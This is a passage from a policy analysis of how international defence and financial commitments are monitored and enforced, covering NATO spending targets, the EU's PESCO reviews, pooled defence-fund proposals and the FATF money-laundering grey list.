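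Five allies should already exceed 3.5 per cent in 2026: Greece at 3.65 per cent, Poland at 4.68, and the Baltic states at between 4.92 (Latvia) and 5.33 (Lithuania). NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) predicts that 17 allies will reach the 1.5 per cent target for related spending nine years early. It seems unlikely that so many governments found so much new money in a year. The category can include roads, networks and industrial subsidies that they may have been paying for anyway, and ICDS notes that the official spending figures do not cover this category.

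### What made the allies spend more

NATO published its table throughout this period, so the table alone cannot explain why spending grew faster after 2022. According to CSIS, European allies and Canada raised their spending by 33 per cent in real terms between 2014 and 2022, and by 54 per cent between 2022 and 2025. That is about 3.6 per cent a year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and 15.5 per cent a year after it. New members may account for some of the increase, since NATO's total for this group includes Finland from 2023 and Sweden from 2024. But spending also rose by nearly 20 per cent in 2025, when no country joined.

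Geography also suggests that fear of Russia was the main reason allies spent more. The three Baltic states and Poland, which all border Russian territory, spend far more than 2 per cent. An ally that spends 4.68 per cent is plainly not doing so to stay off a list of countries below 2 per cent. *Setting targets* (Becker, Poast and Haesebrouck, 2025) explains why allies agreed to the Wales pledge, and largely kept it, with a theory first developed for environmental treaties. In that theory, a state's position depends on how vulnerable it is and how much it would cost to act.

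The target does seem to have influenced some of the others. Ten countries reported spending between 2.00 and 2.05 per cent, which has no military rationale, and presumably they chose that level because people would check whether they had reached 2 per cent. Three of the ten had not actually spent that much, so the target influenced some of what governments reported rather than what they bought.

*Pledge and Forget?* (Becker, 2024) tests the effect of the Wales pledge by comparing Denmark and Norway, which made it, with Finland and Sweden, which were then outside NATO. All four are in the same region, so Russia's behaviour should have alarmed them to a roughly similar degree. Becker concludes that the pledge raised spending, particularly on equipment, and credits NATO's ability to let allies influence one another's planning in public and in private. The comparison is clever, but it rests on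 very few countries. It also cannot separate the effect of the published table from that of the private review, or either from the effect of the American guarantee that Denmark and Norway relied on and the other two lacked.

Criticism from Washington has a poorer record. In *Transatlantic Shakedown*, Becker, Kreps and colleagues (2024) matched US presidents' statements about allies with data on four kinds of defence spending, and found that negative language was "at best ineffective" and might even reduce contributions in the long run. Presidents probably complain most about the allies least inclined to spend, which would make their complaints look less useful than they are. Recent figures also give some reason to doubt that American pressure determined how fast spending rose. DW reports that European and Canadian spending grew by more than 19 per cent in each of two consecutive years. The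 first was 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office, although allies could already see that he might.

Domestic politics also affects defence spending. In *Does a Change of Government Influence Compliance with International Agreements?*, Blum and Potrafke (2020) studied NATO members' military spending from 2010 to 2018. Among countries still below 2 per cent, the share of GDP spent on defence grew more slowly after a large change of government, such as a switch from right to left. In a press release from the ifo Institute (2019), Potrafke argued that agreements should be designed so that countries still benefit from complying after a change of government, especially in an organisation like NATO that imposes no sanctions. This supports Brewster's point that a government in office for a limited time decides whether to comply, but the country's reputation suffers if it doesn't.

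When NATO's annual report of March 2026 put Czechia's defence spending at 2.01 per cent of GDP, a former defence minister said this proved her government had not cheated, according to Lidovky.cz's *Výdaje na obranu budou prioritou, vzkázal šéf NATO. Česku hrozí propad* (2026). Three months later, NATO Secretary General Mark Rutte announced that Czechia had missed the target after all. The new prime minister, Andrej Babiš, blamed the previous government and said his own would try to reach 2 per cent but had never promised to succeed.

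Even so, Czechia and Albania increased their budgets before the Ankara summit in July 2026, after what ANP's *NAVO* (2026) describes as heavy pressure. NATO now expects both to pass 2 per cent. This is the closest the NATO evidence comes to showing laggards improve after being named, but allies had also warned Albania that it might lose the next summit, which it was due to host. In November, Albania's prime minister said the country would not host a summit in 2027 but might in 2028. Fakti.bg's *NATO postpones Albania summit until after 2027* (2026) reports that Rutte called the change a matter of organisation.

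It is unclear whether Albania was being punished. Tirana Times' *NATO Summit in Albania in Doubt Amid Alliance Uncertainty* (2026) lists other possible reasons, including anti-government protests in Albania and a wish among diplomats to hold fewer summits with Trump. By then NATO expected Albania to spend 2.15 per cent of GDP in 2026, a higher share than Spain or Belgium, so a punishment would have been poorly timed. States have less reason to catch up on spending if they lose their reward after doing so.

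### Judging an ally in 2029

The Hague commitment sets a level for 2035, but an assessor will want to judge progress before then. An ally that spends 2.0 per cent of GDP on core defence in 2025 and follows a straight path to 3.5 per cent adds 0.15 points a year, so it should be at 2.6 per cent in 2029. The table compares this path with two others. In the second, an ally reports the same figures, but from 2027 its total includes 0.3 points of road building that does not meet NATO's definition. In the third, an ally stays at 2.0 per cent until 2031 and then rises to 3.5 per cent in four years.

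| Year | Straight path | Relabelled roads, true figure | Late surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2027 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2029 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2031 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 2033 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.75 |
| 2035 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 |

An assessor that accepted the reported figures in 2029 would pass the ally that includes roads in its total, which reports 2.6 per cent, and fail the one that reports 2.0 per cent. By 2035 the first ally has missed the target and the second has reached it. To avoid wrongly passing the first ally, the assessor has to check what the total includes. The Czech budget for 2026, for example, put defence spending at about 185 billion koruna, or 2.07 per cent of GDP, but some 30 billion of this came from other ministries, largely for transport. Experts told Lidovky.cz that NATO would probably refuse to count the transport money, and that spending on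 the armed forces themselves would come to only about 1.73 per cent. A deputy prime minister defended including it, arguing that such infrastructure is closely tied to defence. That argument may be right under the Hague terms, as long as the roads count towards the 1.5 per cent and not the 3.5 per cent.

The late surge is a harder case, because the ally keeps its promise for 2035 but contributes much less along the way. If GDP stays constant, the straight path adds extra spending worth 8.25 per cent of one year's GDP over the decade, while the late surge adds 3.75 per cent. The other allies would have covered the difference. Such a path is hard to call "incremental", so the assessor could object to the annual plan before the shortfall became large. The assessor would also need evidence that the later rise would happen, such as signed contracts or a budget law covering several years, because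 in 2029 it could not otherwise tell a country that will surge from one that will not. The Wales pledge followed a similar path. By 2022, eight years into the ten-year pledge, only seven allies had reached 2 per cent. An assessor that year could reasonably have expected the pledge to fail, and might have been right had Russia not invaded Ukraine.

### Spain's disputed promise

Before assessing Spain, an assessor would have to decide whether the Hague spending target applies to it. CSIS reports that Spain reached an agreement with NATO exempting it from the target. But Hegseth speaks of a pledge by all 32 members, according to Brussels Signal's *US demands a 'hardline' NATO and warns it will name allies*, and NATO mentions no exception in its own description of the commitment.

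Spain reported spending about 2 per cent of GDP in 2025. If its exemption holds, Spain is still bound by the 2 per cent it promised in Vilnius, and could comply in 2029 without raising that share. If the joint declaration binds every ally, Spain should be spending about 2.6 per cent by then. The argument for the first reading is that international commitments rest on consent, and Spain withheld its consent to the higher target. The argument for the second is that the Hague pledge was meant to impress Russia and Washington as a promise by the whole alliance, and a member should not share the credit while privately excusing itself. The first reading seems stronger as a matter of obligation, provided that NATO did agree to the exemption, but exempting one ally makes the target harder to defend to the others.

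Other members besides Spain also have doubts. In *Beyond "5% of GDP"*, Müllner coded the public positions of 25 members and found strong support mainly on the eastern flank and in the United Kingdom. Other governments accepted, reinterpreted, postponed or resisted the pledge.

The capability review might offer a way round the dispute, because the allies want forces from Spain and the percentage is only a means of getting them. If Spain can supply everything in its package for less than 3.5 per cent, the other allies lose nothing. If it cannot, it is free-riding, because it promised those forces whatever it agreed about spending. But the analysis that would settle the question is confidential, so the public argument is still about the percentage.

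### American threats in 2026

On 18 June 2026 Hegseth told NATO's defence ministers that an era of "freeriding" was over. He said Washington would be frank, in private and in public, about allies that needed to do more, but CBS News' *Hegseth announces review of U.S. forces in Europe, blasts "shameful" NATO allies* noted that he named no specific countries in his criticism that day. He also announced a six-month review of the roughly 80,000 American troops in Europe and said some countries would fail it. Two weeks earlier the United States had told its allies that in a crisis it would no longer supply an aircraft carrier, refuelling planes and dozens of fighter jets, according to AP's *Pentagon chief lashes out at NATO allies and announces a review*.

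If Washington only published a list, any sanction would be reputational. Once troop numbers in a country depend on that list, the sanction is material, because the country could lose protection. The list may still embarrass a government in front of its voters, but if that government then raises its budget, nobody can tell whether it acted from shame or to keep the troops.

The United States also fails the tests of an independent assessor, because it is a member of the alliance, chose the criteria, and makes both the finding and the decision. An outside body might have commented on American spending too, which The National's *Which Nato allies spend the most on defence* (2026) puts at 3.71 per cent of GDP in 2014 and about 3.2 per cent now. On a straight path from 3.19 per cent in 2025 to the alliance's target, the United States should reach 3.22 per cent in 2026, but NATO estimates 3.17.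 The gap is tiny, and the large increase Hegseth plans for 2027 would close it.

The review's criteria are a more serious problem, since they go well beyond spending. Hegseth said that the review should also secure American access to bases and airspace, which some allies had restricted during the US-Israeli war on Iran. Stewart (2026), in *Exclusive-Pentagon's NATO review preparing troop options for Hegseth by November 6*, reports that allies feared the review would punish countries that Trump believed had failed to support the war. Judging allies on both spending and support for the war weakens their incentive to spend. Suppose an ally values the American troops it hosts at 20 and has a 60 per cent chance of losing them if it underspends. If meeting the target removes that risk, it reduces the ally's expected loss by 12. If the ally would still face a 50 per cent chance because it refused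 the use of a base, meeting the target reduces its expected loss by only 2.

Germany has reason to make this calculation. It is expected to spend 2.69 per cent of GDP in 2026, and Rutte expects it to reach 3.5 per cent in 2029, six years early. The Pentagon nevertheless ordered 5,000 troops out of the country in May, after Trump and Chancellor Friedrich Merz clashed over German criticism of the war.

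By November, European governments expected a cut of about 5,000 US troops, after earlier fearing one of as many as 25,000, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon eyes smaller troop cuts across Europe in reversal* (2026). Its unnamed sources gave two reasons for the smaller cut. Washington looked favourably on the allies' higher spending, which is how a conditional threat ought to work, and the Pentagon had realised how much it relied on European bases for the war with Iran. The second reason recalls Olson and Zeckhauser's doubts about expelling an ally, because the United States would also hurt itself by leaving. Congress had also barred cuts below 76,000 troops without consultation and a detailed study of the risks.

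By late November the Pentagon had still not announced a decision on US troops in Europe, and allies expected to wait until 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *US postpones decision on its troops in Europe until 2027* (2026). Most of the troops who leave will probably come from Germany, which hosts the largest contingent, while Poland and other allies on the eastern flank could receive more. If so, the clearest reward will go to allies that already had the strongest reasons of their own to spend on defence.

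## The European Union's yearly review of defence commitments

The European Union (EU) also reviews its members' defence promises every year, through a scheme called Permanent Structured Cooperation, or PESCO. Twenty-five states launched it in December 2017. Denmark joined in 2023, so Malta is now the only EU member outside it. Every participant accepts 20 "more binding commitments", which are part of EU law. Smaller groups of participants run joint projects to develop equipment, training or headquarters.

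The commitments cover spending, common planning, forces that are ready to deploy, gaps in Europe's capabilities, and joint equipment programmes. Biscop (2018) picks out the most concrete ones in *European Defence*, an early case for giving the scheme a chance. Members promise to raise their defence budgets regularly in real terms, to put 20 per cent of defence spending into investment and 2 per cent into research and technology, and to join at least one project of strategic value. They do not promise a budget of any particular size because, Biscop explains, many of them were unlikely ever to spend the 2 per cent of GDP they had promised NATO, and the EU could hardly set a lower figure.

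The members also disagreed at the start about who should join. *PESCO at the Crossroads* (Hofer and Leuprecht, 2026) reports that France wanted a small vanguard with strict entry criteria, while Germany wanted as many states as possible. The compromise admitted nearly everyone and let each state set its own timetable for reaching the targets. By Downs and colleagues' test, this was a shallow agreement, because a state can easily meet a deadline it chooses itself.

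### From national plan to published recommendation

Each government files a national implementation plan by 10 March explaining how it is meeting the 20 commitments, and the other participants can read it. A secretariat drawn from the EU's defence agency, diplomatic service and military staff then assesses the plans. By July the High Representative, who leads EU foreign policy, sends a report covering each state to the Council, where ministers from the member governments meet. The EU's military committee gives its advice, and by November the Council adopts a recommendation on members' progress. In 2023 the Council received the report on 25 July and adopted its recommendation on 13 November.

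Verification is the weakest part of this cycle. The EEAS's *Annual Report on the Status of PESCO Implementation* (2021), which the EU's diplomatic service prepared for the High Representative, relies on the governments' own plans. The secretariat discussed the plans separately with 20 governments, at their request. The report criticises the plans for dwelling on past achievements and leaving it unclear what states are doing to strengthen Europe's defence industry. It describes no inspections. The military staff presumably know which states have sent troops to EU missions, so they could check some claims against their own records, but claims about future plans are much harder to check.

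Biscop notes that PESCO's members take almost all their decisions unanimously, so a state can block criticism of itself in the published recommendation. NATO's capability review at least sets aside the objection of the ally under review.

### What governments read and what the public reads

In July 2022 the Council released a copy of the 2021 report with many passages blacked out, including whole pages of findings. The recommendations for each state are in a separate attachment classified "EU Restricted", so governments receive a judgement on every member that voters do not see.

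A footnote in the released copy shows roughly what the secret part must contain. It gives the number of states that had met the Council's objectives for 2018 to 2020 under each commitment. For five commitments, between 19 and 24 of the 25 states had met them. For nine others, at most seven states had, and for three of those nine, only two had. The counts total 205 out of a possible 500, so the average state had met the objectives for about eight of its 20 commitments.

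The totals in the footnote do not show which governments are behind, or whether they form a distinct group. All 25 governments could have similar, middling records, in which case the objectives may be too hard or too vague. Or 12 governments could have met the objectives for about 13 commitments each while the other 13 governments met them for fewer than four each, which would mean that about half the members are leaving the work to the rest.

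The Council's published recommendation is vaguer still. In the Council of the European Union's *Assessing the progress made by the participating Member States to fulfil commitments* (2023), ministers praise the members for having "stepped up their efforts" and report that defence spending grew by 12 per cent in 2023. They also admit that spending on research and technology had fallen from 1.7 to 1.1 per cent of defence budgets, against a benchmark of 2 per cent, and that members had "not yet sufficiently prioritised" working together to fill gaps in their capabilities. But they describe the members as a group and do not name any state that fell short. The ministers call on each member to act on the findings in the High Representative's report, which the public cannot read in full.

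These two documents come from different years, so comparing them cannot show what ministers left out of any one report. They do show that voters cannot judge a particular government from the public version. The research benchmark makes this worse because it applies to the members' combined spending. If together they spend 1.1 per cent, each can say the others should have spent more.

Military secrecy justifies withholding some findings about individual states, as it does at NATO, but it hardly applies to research budgets or joint purchasing. The EU's defence agency already publishes each country's defence spending, so the Council could presumably publish each state's results on some commitments without revealing a military weakness.

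### The power to suspend a member

Article 46(4) of the EU Treaty allows the Council to suspend a member that no longer meets its commitments. The state first has a period for consultation and a chance to correct the failure. The other members then decide by qualified majority, a weighted vote that no single state can block.

Under the voting rules, a state can stop ministers from publishing criticism of it but not from suspending it. Oddly, this means that members could agree more easily on suspension, the harshest penalty, than on published criticism that names the state.

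In practice they have agreed on neither. Biscop called suspension a "nuclear option" that members were unlikely to use, and Hofer and Leuprecht confirm that the Council has never suspended a state for failing to comply. One reason may be that strict enforcement would leave hardly any members in the scheme, since in 2021 the average member had met the objectives for eight commitments out of 20. Brewster's objection also applies, because suspending a state would deprive the others of whatever it does contribute.

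It is also unclear whether suspension would hurt a state much. PESCO has no money of its own. The European Defence Fund, which funds military research and development, offers a 10 per cent bonus to projects linked to PESCO, and a suspended state might lose its share of them. But the bonus depends on the project, not on the members' wider record, so a government can benefit from it while ignoring most of its other commitments. If governments are confident the Council will never suspend anyone, M in the compliance inequality is close to zero whatever the treaty allows.

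Zettelmeyer, Steinbach and Wolff (2025), in *The proposed European Defence Mechanism*, argue that the EU's courts could not enforce promises of joint procurement made through existing EU bodies, because the treaties exempt goods related to national security from the single market. A commitment can therefore be legally binding even if no judge can order a government to keep it.

### Lasting, but not complying

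Biscop's main argument for PESCO was that its legal form would make it last. Earlier European defence schemes had faded after a year or two, once it was clear that states would do nothing. PESCO's members had written a yearly assessment into EU law, so each government would have to keep explaining its failures to the other members, its parliament and the public.

He was right that it would last. The reviews have continued through a pandemic and a war, and the number of projects has grown from 17 to 83. By contrast, France's European Intervention Initiative, a rival scheme outside the EU, has stayed largely informal and, according to Hofer and Leuprecht, has struggled to produce tangible results. The EU Treaty has provided for PESCO since 2009, but member states left it unused for eight years, until Russia's annexation of Crimea, Britain's vote to leave the EU and Donald Trump's doubts about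 NATO changed their minds. The treaty article was not enough to start the scheme, but its legal form seems to have preserved it once governments wanted it.

The rest of Biscop's prediction has proved less accurate. Governments explain themselves to one another, but the public cannot see the findings on individual states. Biscop had asked for "clear and firm language" about each member and complete transparency. Two years later he was more critical, and his paper *European Defence and PESCO* (2020) included a chapter headed "A culture of non-compliance".

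That October the EU's diplomatic service reached a similar conclusion in the scheme's first strategic review, a broader assessment held at the end of each phase. Agence Europe's *Member States participating in PESCO must step up their efforts* (2020) reports that the service wanted members to work harder on the commitments. The ministers left all 20 commitments unchanged and set the end of 2025 as the deadline for fulfilling them. They also decided that in 2022 and 2024 each plan should come with a political statement about the country's achievements and priorities. A statement signed by a minister may make it harder for a country to disown its plan, but it gives the assessor no new evidence.

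In 2023, after six years of assessing the commitments, the Council said that members would find them easier to fulfil if they were more specific, measurable and tied to dates. It also launched a second strategic review, in which members were to decide on new commitments for the years after 2025. When ministers reported the results in November 2024, they asked for better projects, closer links with the EU's defence funds, and ways to involve Ukraine.

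### The record of the joint projects

Joint projects ought to be easier to assess than the commitments, because assessors can check whether a project has produced something. Hofer and Leuprecht examined all 83 projects as they stood in July 2025. Ten had reached the closing phase: four had met their objectives, and six had ended without meeting them. Another 31 were under way, and 42 were still in the idea or planning stage. The typical project is planned to take about seven years, so many of the newer ones have not had time to succeed or fail.

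Even so, progress has been slower than ministers hoped. In 2020 they expected 26 projects to deliver "concrete results" by the end of 2025. The number of completed projects, four, is a poor measure of progress towards that goal, because a project can produce something useful before it finishes. An unfinished project, a Lithuanian-led group of cyber response teams, sent help to Ukraine in February 2022. A completed project may also have achieved little. One of the four was a plan for assembling crisis forces, which a senior officer had described to Biscop as "no more than an Excel sheet". Hofer and Leuprecht nevertheless credit it with making the EU's standby battlegroups readier.

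Biscop also expected joint projects to bind states more tightly than general promises, because a government that withdrew would anger its partners. France has since cancelled three projects it led, including an upgrade of the Tiger attack helicopter. Hofer and Leuprecht attribute the cancellations mainly to changes in national priorities or a lack of support from partners. Either the risk of angering its partners did not deter France, or they were not very angry. Cancelling a weak project can also be sensible, and the Council has urged members to close projects that are not making progress. An assessor would therefore have to look at why a project ended before counting it as a broken promise.

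The European Court of Auditors' *EU defence policy in the spotlight* (2026) covers a longer record of missed targets. In 2007 European defence ministers agreed that 35 per cent of spending on equipment should go to joint purchases. By 2021 the share was about 18 per cent. The ministers never set national targets, so no government was individually in breach. Since 2022 the EU's defence agency has not consistently reported the figure, because member states have sent it incomplete data. Its reporting is plainly not independent of the governments it covers, and nobody publishes a list of those that sent incomplete data.

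The European Court of Auditors could not easily take over the job of assessor. Its 2026 document is a review of mostly public information, not an audit. It repeats the defence agency's statement that every EU member in NATO spent at least 2 per cent of GDP on defence in 2025, which NATO's revised figures for Czechia and Slovenia contradict. The Court's mandate covers EU money but not the military costs that states bear themselves. The Court would like to audit every body that carries out EU policy, but that would still not give it the power to judge whether each government had kept its promises. It also warns that a meaningful public report is hard to write when much of the evidence is classified.

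### Whether to rank the members

In 2020, Tania Latici, then an analyst at the European Parliament's research service, discussed ranking PESCO's members by how well they complied, along with the objection that a ranking could backfire. A ranking is attractive because a government can ignore a paragraph addressed to all 26 members more easily than a place at the bottom of a list. But the objection also deserves weight, because PESCO's members control so much of their own assessment.

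Member governments decide together what counts as success. When the High Representative reported in July 2021, they had not yet agreed on detailed objectives for the period that had begun in January; they adopted them in November. If a low ranking became embarrassing, governments would have a stronger reason to insist on easier objectives, and each of them has a veto. Governments also write the plans that the secretariat assesses, so without better verification a ranking might favour whichever government wrote the most flattering plan. The corruption of the World Bank's *Doing Business* index shows that states may also put pressure on the people who compile a ranking.

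Even an honest ranking might mislead, because the 20 commitments are not equally important. Poland is among the EU's biggest defence spenders relative to GDP, but it takes part in relatively few PESCO projects. Hofer and Leuprecht explain that it has preferred to buy weapons quickly from South Korea and the United States. A ranking that gave much weight to joint projects could place Poland below countries that would contribute far less in a war. Poland's low rank would correctly reflect that it cooperates less, but many readers would conclude that it was free-riding.

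Publishing each state's result on each commitment, without combining them into a total, would avoid the problem of weighting. It would also let a Polish voter see that the government had neglected joint projects and judge whether that mattered. It would not stop governments from weakening the objectives, so the assessor would also need to set the method before the results came in.

### Proposals to pool the money

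Several recent proposals would have governments pay into a common fund or borrow together, instead of promising to coordinate their separate budgets. This would change enforcement, because the fund's managers would know which members had paid and might be able to withhold equipment or loans from those that had not. But the published plans describe the borrowing in more detail than the enforcement.

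| Proposal | Who would check members | What a defaulter would lose |
|---|---|---|
| European Defence Mechanism | Not stated | Fair access to other members' defence markets, and possibly membership |
| Joint European defence bonds | Not stated | Not stated |
| Multilateral Defence Mechanism | Not stated | Not stated |

*The governance and funding of European rearmament* (2025), a paper from the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, proposes a European Defence Mechanism that states inside and outside the EU could join by treaty. Members would buy shares and vote in proportion to their holdings. The mechanism would borrow money, buy weapons for its members in agreed areas, and own expensive shared assets such as military satellites. Members would have to open their defence contracts to one another's companies and stop subsidising their own.

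A member that broke these rules could face sanctions up to suspension. Zettelmeyer and colleagues, who designed the mechanism, add that the other members could discriminate against its arms companies. This material sanction partly answers Brewster's objection about pooled agreements, because members can exclude one country's firms while keeping the market open among themselves. They would lose some competition, which would matter more if the offender were France or Germany. The threat would also deter countries with large arms exporters more than those that make few weapons, since a country with only one factory could favour it at little risk.

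Neither paper names a body that would decide whether a member had broken the rules, or explains whether the accused member could vote on its own punishment. If it could, weighting votes by shares would protect the largest states most. Some breaches would be easy to spot without a special assessor. For example, a government could hardly hide an order for tanks if the treaty reserved tanks for joint purchase. Favouritism is harder to prove, because a ministry can write a specification that only its national champion meets. Bruegel's proposal would limit this by making joint tenders describe what a weapon must be able to do rather than its technical design. An investigator would probably still be needed to find hidden subsidies.

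The mechanism would also not prevent one form of free-riding. Each member could decide how many jointly purchased weapons to order, or order none. Like Little Atlantis, a state that ordered none would be protected by its neighbours' weapons without breaking any promise. It would still have to pay its share of the satellites and other common assets, so the mechanism would spread those costs more reliably than the cost of ordinary arms.

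In *European defence governance and financing*, Hildebrand, Rey and Schularick propose joint borrowing on a larger scale. A group of willing EU countries would spend an extra 1 per cent of GDP a year for ten years on technologies such as missile defence, satellites and military software. They would fund this with joint bonds and roll over the debt, so national budgets would contribute nothing during the first decade. By 2035 the debt would be about 10 per cent of GDP. After that, the countries would pay about 0.6 per cent of GDP a year.

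One committee of experts would choose the investments and another would manage the borrowing. The proposal gives neither committee the job of checking whether governments keep their commitments, and it does not say what a government would lose if it stopped paying. If one did stop, the others would have to cover its share, because the members would have "joint and several" liability, which means that lenders could demand the whole debt from any of them.

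The timing makes the omission more serious. No payments would be due for ten years, while the satellites and missile defences went into service. Payments would begin after members had received most of the benefit, and probably after the governments that signed the treaty had left office. The proposal mentions one possible safeguard, setting aside tax revenue such as receipts from value added tax. If that money went to the fund automatically, a government would have to act deliberately and visibly to stop paying. But members would settle the details later, and the proposal does not present this as a way to enforce payment.

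The Multilateral Defence Mechanism has progressed further politically, but it has the fewest public details. In March 2026 the UK government's *Joint statement from Finland, the Netherlands, and the United Kingdom* announced that the three countries were exploring a shared way to finance and buy weapons. Poland had joined them by July. The UK government's *Joint statement from member countries of the Multilateral Defence Mechanism* (2026) promised a move to formal treaty negotiations and repeated the aim of setting up the mechanism by 2027. It mentions no body to check the members and no penalty for defaulting. These omissions are not surprising in a short statement before negotiations, but the treaty's value will partly depend on such terms.

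RUSI's *Allies Should Unite on Defence Finance* (2026), a commentary from a London think tank, explains that the mechanism would lend to members for joint purchases and hold stockpiles of equipment for them to draw on. The debt would at first belong to the mechanism and stay out of national accounts. Britain has set aside £400 million for the plan. RUSI reports that some experts doubt the stockpiles would secure cheap loans, because surplus ammunition has few buyers and costs money to store. Governments could reassure lenders by committing in advance to buy fixed shares of the stockpiles, but this would put the cost back into their own accounts.

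Such a commitment would be much easier to assess than most of PESCO's, since it would specify an amount and a buyer. Lenders would also have a reason to watch the members, because their own money would be at risk. If they began to doubt that one government would pay, they could charge the mechanism more for its next loan. All the members would share the extra cost unless the treaty made that government bear it.

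## The money-laundering grey list

Banks already respond to public assessments of states by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) roughly as lenders might respond to doubts about a joint defence fund. FATF sets the global standards for stopping money laundering and terrorist financing. The G7 founded it in 1989, and it now has about 40 members. Most other countries belong to regional bodies that have promised to follow its rules. The rules are not legally binding, and for its first decade FATF relied on members to press one another to comply. In 2000 it began to name countries that fell short, and since 2010 it has used the present system of two lists.

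Countries on the grey list, officially "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", have serious gaps in their defences against money laundering but have agreed to close them by set dates. Countries on the black list have done too little or will not cooperate, and FATF asks other governments to take measures against them. Business Standard's *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list* (2026) lists 22 countries on the grey list in February 2026. Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq joined in June while Algeria and Namibia left, according to the New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs' *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2026). National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) reports that four more left on 30 October and none joined, so 18 remain. Iran, North Korea and Myanmar are the three countries on the black list.

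The grey list is probably the best evidence that publicly naming states can lead them to change their laws. But the pressure on listed countries is not only reputational, because governments punish banks that ignore money-laundering risks, and countries that do nothing can be moved to the black list.

### One evaluation from start to finish

An evaluation takes more than a year. FATF's secretariat sets the dates at least six months before a team visits the country (Lagarda and Verastegui, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, 2026). The team usually has five experts, volunteered by other governments, and includes specialists in law, finance and policing. The country answers a questionnaire about its laws and sends the team documents and data. The experts then spend about ten working days in the country, asking officials how the system works in practice.

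The team gives two sets of ratings. The first covers a country's rules, such as whether banks must identify their customers, and is based on 40 recommendations. The second covers how well the system works and is based on 11 "immediate outcomes" (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025). A country that criminalises funding terrorists can earn a good rating for its law but a poor one for effectiveness if prosecutors never use the law.

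The country sees the draft report, comments on it and meets the team to settle disagreements about the ratings. The report goes to the plenary, the meeting of FATF's members, at least 27 weeks after the visit. The plenary has the final say over the report's content and wording.

A country with enough failing ratings becomes eligible for listing. In the previous round of evaluations, a country was eligible if it received 20 failing ratings out of 40 for its laws or six "low" ratings out of 11 for effectiveness. For the round that began in late 2025, FATF also considers how much the country matters to the financial system. Among countries with poor reports, it gives priority to its own members, to countries that the World Bank classes as high-income (unless they have two banks or fewer), and to countries whose financial sectors exceed $10 billion (FATF, 2024). It gives priority to a country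 on the United Nations' list of least developed countries only if it agrees that the country poses a significant risk.

An eligible country normally has a year under observation to fix the worst problems, and a least developed country may get two. If the country makes too little progress, FATF agrees an action plan with its government and publishes the country's name. The government then reports on its progress until FATF judges the plan largely complete. A team visits again to check that the reforms are real and likely to last, and the plenary votes to remove the country from the list or keep it there.

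FATF relies on peer review, so it fails the test of independence. Officials from other governments write the report, and the members decide its content and what happens next. Two differences from the EU's defence review still seem to matter a great deal. The public can read each country's ratings, and banks react to the listing on their own, so the members do not have to agree on a penalty.

### How a listing makes banking more expensive

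Julia Morse, a political scientist who wrote *The Bankers' Blacklist*, calls this reaction "unofficial market enforcement". Regulators punish banks that fail to check who their customers are or to look harder at risky ones. Fines for such failures came to nearly $2 billion in 2021, and Standard Chartered once had to pay $1.1 billion for money laundering and sanctions breaches. But the rules leave each bank to decide which customers are risky, and a customer's country is one of the main things it considers. Banks can put FATF's list straight into their risk models as a simple, credible indicator of country risk.

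After a listing, foreign banks ask more questions about payments to and from the country, so transfers take longer and cost more. Some banks stop doing business there, since a small market may not be worth the trouble. Local banks and companies bear much of the cost and start asking their government to comply, even though banks don't usually lobby for stricter regulation of themselves.

A grey-listed country can lose business without any government ordering banks to avoid it. FATF does not ask banks to apply extra checks to every customer with a link to a grey-listed country, and National Law Review advises American banks that their legal duties come from domestic law. The loss is therefore strictly reputational, because it happens only when banks trust the country less. Banks decide how to treat customers linked to the country, but they would probably care much less about FATF's opinion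 if regulators did not fine them.

The grey list largely avoids Brewster's objection that members of a pooled agreement hurt themselves when they exclude a laggard. A bank in London loses only a few fees if it drops a customer in a small economy, and other states keep whatever protection that country's cooperation gave them. Ministers also do not have to vote for sanctions against a friendly government.

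### The spread of laws against terrorist financing

About 20 countries had strong laws against funding terrorists in 2009, and more than 100 did by 2015. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) attributes much of this change to the list that FATF introduced in February 2010.

Morse compared how quickly listed and unlisted countries adopted a strong law. After 60 months, an unlisted country had about a 25 per cent chance of having adopted one, while almost every listed country had. Overall, Morse found that listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt such a law. The listed countries that depended most on cross-border banking adopted one fastest, which fits the idea that the pressure came from banks.

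Selection bias is less of a concern here than in most studies of public criticism. FATF lists the countries with the weakest rules, which should make listed countries look worse. In 2009 none of the countries it later listed had a strong law, compared with about 20 per cent of those it never listed, but the listed group went on to have the larger share with strong laws.

However, a listed country also gets an action plan that identifies the laws it lacks, and experts help its government write them. Some governments may have needed the advice more than the pressure. Nearly every country now has a strong law, including many that FATF never listed. Those countries may have acted to stay off the list, in which case comparing them with listed countries understates its influence. Or they might have passed such laws anyway, and listing may only have led other countries to do so sooner.

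Two of Morse's examples suggest that governments also feared what might come after the grey list. International lending to banks in the Philippines barely changed when FATF first listed the country, but dropped sharply once it faced a higher level of listing. The companies that handled money sent home by Filipino workers pushed hard for reform. Turkey, a FATF member, moved so slowly that FATF threatened to suspend it, which would have been a material sanction. Turkey changed its law only after that threat.

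### How much money listed countries lose

If markets enforce FATF's rules, capital inflows should fall when FATF lists a country. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, gives the best-known estimate, an average fall of 7.6 per cent of GDP.

The effect of listing is hard to isolate because a country with weak financial rules may also have other problems that put investors off. Kida and Paetzold started with 2,842 possible control variables, such as exchange rates, credit ratings and American interest rates. They used lasso, a machine-learning method, to select those that helped predict either capital flows or listing, then estimated the effect of listing with those held constant. Their main sample covered 81 mostly emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017, of which FATF had listed 28. The 95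 per cent confidence interval for the fall in capital inflows ran from 4.6 to 10.5 per cent of GDP. Foreign direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other inflows such as bank loans each fell by roughly 3 to 3.6 per cent of GDP.

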